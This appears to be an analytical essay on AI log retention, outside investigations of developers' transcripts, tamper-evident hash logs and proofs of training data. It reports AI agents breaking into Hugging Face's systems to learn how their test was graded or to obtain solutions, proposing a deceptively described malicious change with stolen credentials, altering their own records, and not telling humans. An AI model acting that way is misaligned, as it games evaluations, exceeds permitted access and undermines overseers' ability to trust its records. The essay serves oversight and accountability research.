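Customer storage clearly improves on ordinary zero retention if a thief has stolen the bank's API key. The thief can send requests from their own computer, so the bank's internal systems would not record them, and under zero retention the provider would discard them. A copy in the bank's storage may be the only evidence of what the thief did. OpenAI tells customers to investigate alerts using information in their own systems, but that will be little help here unless customers can also read the encrypted records.

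The two customer-held designs also make it harder to use the logs in an unrelated lawsuit. The Times needed only one court order to preserve the chats of most ChatGPT users. In the United States, litigants can demand documents that the other side controls and subpoena outsiders, so a court could still order a bank to hand over its copy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the provider could obtain customer-held logs through that suit. If not, the publishers would have to seek the logs from each customer separately.

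### When the model or the customer is the suspect

A monitor has to recognise that something looks wrong, which it can do wherever the text is stored, as long as its software can read it, whereas an investigator has to find out what happened and why. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia makes a similar distinction, saying that OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert, and that Private Safety Processing isn't a forensic record.

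Suppose that nobody attacked the bank and its agent broke into another company's server on its own. Anthropic changed its mind about its own models' break-ins after restarting the models from points in stored transcripts. Repeating that experiment here would require both the transcript, which only the bank has, and the model's weights, which only the developer has. The bank can share the transcript, but it may not want to if the transcript contains client data or shows that the bank gave the agent too much freedom.

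A dishonest customer is a harder problem because it receives the alert about its own conduct and controls the storage that holds the evidence. If the customer emptied that storage, OpenAI's index could show that a record should exist, but OpenAI couldn't rebuild the text from it. OpenAI could still suspend the account, but it would have much less to offer a victim trying to learn what the attacker had taken or a prosecutor trying to establish what the attacker had intended.

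Only OpenAI's transcripts showed whose agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had them because the attack happened during a test it was running. If a customer with its own storage had directed the attack, the transcripts would have been in that customer's account.

OpenAI has one way to deal with such customers, which it calls Safety Retention. It can withdraw zero retention from a specific customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, then store and read the requests that its classifiers flag. But it promises to notify the customer in writing first, which a criminal would take as a warning to leave. OpenAI also couldn't recover requests made before the change.

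Anthropic's position is less clear. According to its documentation, Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years even under zero-retention arrangements, but it tells Enterprise Frontier Safeguards customers that flags go to the customer and that no Anthropic employee needs to review them. If the two-year exception applies to these customers, Anthropic could investigate a dishonest one, but the privacy promise is weaker than it sounds. Otherwise, the promise is strong, but it also protects a dishonest customer from investigation.

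Separate stores also help attackers who use several companies' accounts. Suppose the first two requests had come through the bank and the last two through a retailer. Anthropic could have connected them under its 30-day rule. With separate stores, each company has half the evidence, and the provider's software can connect the halves only by comparing one customer's traffic with another's, which a bank might not allow.

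How much this matters depends on who gets the arrangement. A large bank has regulators, a security department and a reputation to lose, and if someone misuses its account, the culprit is most likely a thief or a rogue employee whom the bank wants to catch. An unknown company that opened an account last week offers none of these assurances. Software firms that resell access to a model fall in between, because they may be honest but know little about their users.

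Anthropic requires people it approves for advanced cybersecurity work to accept data retention, unless their organisation already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. That exception is reasonable only if Anthropic checks the exempt organisations more carefully than the rest.

A stricter design could cover dishonest customers too. The customer would store the log where nobody can erase it before the 30 days are up, and an independent party would hold a second key that it could use only under a court order. The provider's employees still couldn't browse the text, and a suspect couldn't destroy it. But a court could order the log opened in a copyright case as well as a criminal one, unless the law limited what the second key could be used for.

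## Outside investigators and the reliability of the records

In July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders study the transcripts of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings and describes their working conditions in detail, so the case is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from a developer's logs.

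### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first gave the investigators two days at its offices, then invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers at some length. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and wait for staff to collect it.

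By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the test was graded, and about 30 were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' transcripts. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, but none that had done so.

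OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated. These are large omissions, because OpenAI's staff had correctly explained much of the agents' behaviour in June and let the tests continue, a decision nobody asked the investigators to examine.

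The investigators also couldn't run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't restart the model from points in the transcripts, which Anthropic had done with its own models.

### Measuring what was missing

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those.

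OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. This suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, after allowing for authors that the search had missed.

The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI replied that collecting it would take much longer, so the investigators continued with what they had, with the understanding that their report would describe the gaps. After the 30% estimate, OpenAI collected a larger set and invited them back. The prospect of publishing a report with such a large gap may have helped persuade OpenAI to do so.

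The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, covering every run of the hacking test by either of two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the message board's address. When the investigators repeated their test on the combined data, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, they concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

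The extra data also let the investigators correct mistakes. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a name that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others.

Other investigators could use this test whenever two records describe the same events. But it would not reveal an agent that never posted on the board, and both records came from OpenAI.

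Even a complete set of transcripts would have shown only when each run started and ended, not when the agent took each action. The investigators had to estimate the action times, and they checked their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Recording the time of each action from the start would have been far easier.

### AI readers that made mistakes

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was three million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need almost a century of full-time work to finish them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could by hand.

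These AI readers made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis but often failed to highlight the most important findings.

METR also worried that the AI readers were too charitable. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-looking description. The first reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

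GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents, so the investigators were relying on a model they were investigating. They saw no specific case of it lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Future investigators could use a model from another company, if the developer allowed that model to process the transcripts. They could also mix in transcripts that people had already read carefully, to measure how often the model got them wrong.

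The investigators thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But without AI readers, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had. Their broad findings, such as the existence of the message board and the scale of its use, are based on records that they checked in several ways. The counts of agents' motives deserve less confidence, because the investigators did not have time to inspect the classifications carefully.

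### Who chooses the data and who controls publication

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators could say where a redaction affected their conclusions, and they reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

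The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who need an invitation will always face this pressure. The experts who inspected OpenAI's training data under a court's supervision didn't face it, because the company couldn't simply refuse to have them back.

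Anthropic announced a broader agreement with METR in September. It gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate the four break-ins by Claude models. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. These terms would let METR look for the wider pattern that was out of scope at OpenAI. Anthropic found the fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR, before the investigation began.

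METR had much less access when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It used the model through the API and had some information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. A fuller METR assessment, published on 5 November, drew on much more internal information, but it examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not the break-ins.

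In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The three METR researchers read only Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

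Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report made outside reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reading an unredacted report alone can therefore change an outsider's judgement, but reviewers who see only a developer's report can't discover an incident that the developer missed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to its systems. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations as the company's first embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies models' internal calculations.

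The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, a few models and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

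Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that rule, the August investigators could have published little about the Hugging Face attack, because an internal model carried out most of it. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them even though the public won't.

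Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Under the project's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The team can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently.

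| Investigation | Who chooses the data | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | OpenAI, though the investigators could ask for more | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic, whose internal report was the only source | Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither |
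| METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR ran its own tests; Anthropic supplied other information | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI provides selected models and records | Apollo Research, but OpenAI may request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI decides on each request for more | Transluce, but OpenAI may request redactions and internal-only models are excluded |

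METR's new assessment at OpenAI gives outside investigators more choice over what they examine. It covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including the model's attempts, saved versions of the model and the records of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches within it, instead of having to accept transcripts the company has already selected.

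In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

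Von Arx has a good point about the messages. Transcripts can show what the agents did, but finding out why nobody at OpenAI put the early warnings together requires staff interviews and internal messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as voluntary work with credible partners but also argues that it breaks Altman's promise, and both judgements seem fair.

### A log that reveals later changes

An investigator who receives the right transcripts still has to trust that nobody has edited them. Developers can make edits detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Unlike the hashes used to find known abuse images, a cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters a single character. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash.

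Suppose the imagined financial assistant makes three payments. We compute a toy hash for each one by adding the previous hash to the payment, multiplying the sum by 7 and keeping the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so we start from zero.

| Entry | Payment | Original hash | Hash if someone changes payment 2 to $48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $215 | 505 | 505 |
| 2 | $480 | 895 | 871 |
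| 3 | $96 | 937 | 769 |

For the second entry, 505 plus 480 is 985, and seven times that is 6,895, so the hash is 895. If an employee later changes the $480 to $48, the second hash becomes 871. The third hash depends on the second, so it changes from 937 to 769 even though the third payment is unchanged. An investigator who has the original final hash can recalculate the chain and see that the result doesn't match.

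The employee could easily defeat the toy hash by also changing the third payment from $96 to $120, which would make the final hash 937 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.

Someone who controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. The developer therefore has to regularly publish the latest hash or send it to someone it doesn't control, such as a regulator. Publishing it also stops the developer from showing one version of the log to an inspector and another to a court. Neither customers nor the developer should object, because the hash reveals nothing useful about the transcripts.

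If a developer produces a billion transcripts a day, a single chain of hashes would be slow to check. The developer can instead hash the transcripts in pairs, then hash those hashes in pairs, and continue until one hash is left, which takes about 30 rounds. To prove that a transcript was in the log, the developer supplies about 30 other hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. The inspector can then confirm that one customer's transcript is unchanged without seeing anyone else's.

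This method also works with a short retention period. The developer can delete the text after 30 days and keep the hash, which would still confirm a copy the customer had saved. Someone could guess a very short entry, such as "approved", and check the guess against the entry's hash. To prevent this, the program should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

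### Entries that are false or missing

A hash can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If the assistant paid $480 but the log recorded $48, the hashes would be 505, 871 and 769 from the start, and every later check would succeed. The chain of three would also be valid if the assistant made a fourth payment that never reached the log.

METR found that some agents had altered parts of their own records. If a developer hashes a record after an agent has altered it, the hash can only show whether the altered version has changed since then.

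By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way but couldn't rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the board to an outsider every day from 8 July, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had edited or removed messages after they were hashed.

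Other precautions make false entries less likely. A developer can record an agent's actions on a system that the agent can't reach, and compare that record with those of other organisations. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts match that account. The system that starts each run can also number the runs in order, so that an inspector who finds runs 1,041 and 1,043 knows that 1,042 is missing and can ask for it.

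### Proving which data a model was trained on

An investigator who searches a training corpus has to trust that the developer has indexed the data it actually used. Meta's opponents in court had this problem with its claim about magazine issues. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, proposes "proof of training data", a method for checking such claims.

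It works roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters. It also records the exact data it used between checkpoints, in order, along with the code and settings.
2. It gives hashes of these records to a verifier, so it can't swap them for others later.
3. The verifier later gets access to the records and checks them against the hashes. It then picks a segment of the training run and repeats it, starting from one checkpoint and using the recorded data.
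4. If the result is close enough to the next checkpoint, the record of that segment is probably genuine.

The developer must also commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting parameters. Otherwise it could choose the starting parameters afterwards to make a false record look right. The match in the last step is only approximate, because computer chips may round numbers slightly differently each time.

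Repeating the whole run would take too much computation for the verifier. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 20 at random, which takes 2% of the original computation. For Olmo 3's main training run, that would take about 23 hours on the same machines. If the developer had falsified 50 segments, the verifier would have about a 64% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer had falsified only one, the chance would be 2%.

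Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that needs no retraining. A model briefly memorises text it has just trained on, so its error on that text is unusually low at the next checkpoint and then rises partway back. If the developer claims to have used a document in a certain segment but the model's error on it doesn't dip, the claim is doubtful. The verifier can run this test across the whole record and repeat the training for segments that look suspicious. In experiments on small language models such as GPT-2, the researchers' checks caught many kinds of faked training record.

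The memorisation test works only on documents the developer has listed. To find secret additions, the verifier has to rerun the right segment of training and notice a difference larger than normal rounding error. This could catch a large hidden dataset but could easily miss the few hundred poisoned documents needed to plant a hidden trigger.

The records also take up a lot of space. A model with a trillion parameters might need 14 terabytes per checkpoint, including the extra numbers that the training method tracks for each parameter. Storing a thousand checkpoints would cost about $280,000 a month at the price assumed earlier for logs. A frontier developer could afford that, but the verifier would also need secure access to the company's data and parameters, which are its most valuable secrets.

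Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model produces much of its own training data. A verifier would need the stored attempts, the grader's scores, and a way to confirm that the model at that checkpoint wrote those attempts. Developers that discard the attempts can't offer such a proof.

Even a successful proof applies to only one set of parameters. Someone who uses the model through an API can't tell whether the provider is running that version or one it has since trained on other data. To rule this out, the verifier would also have to check the parameters on the provider's servers.
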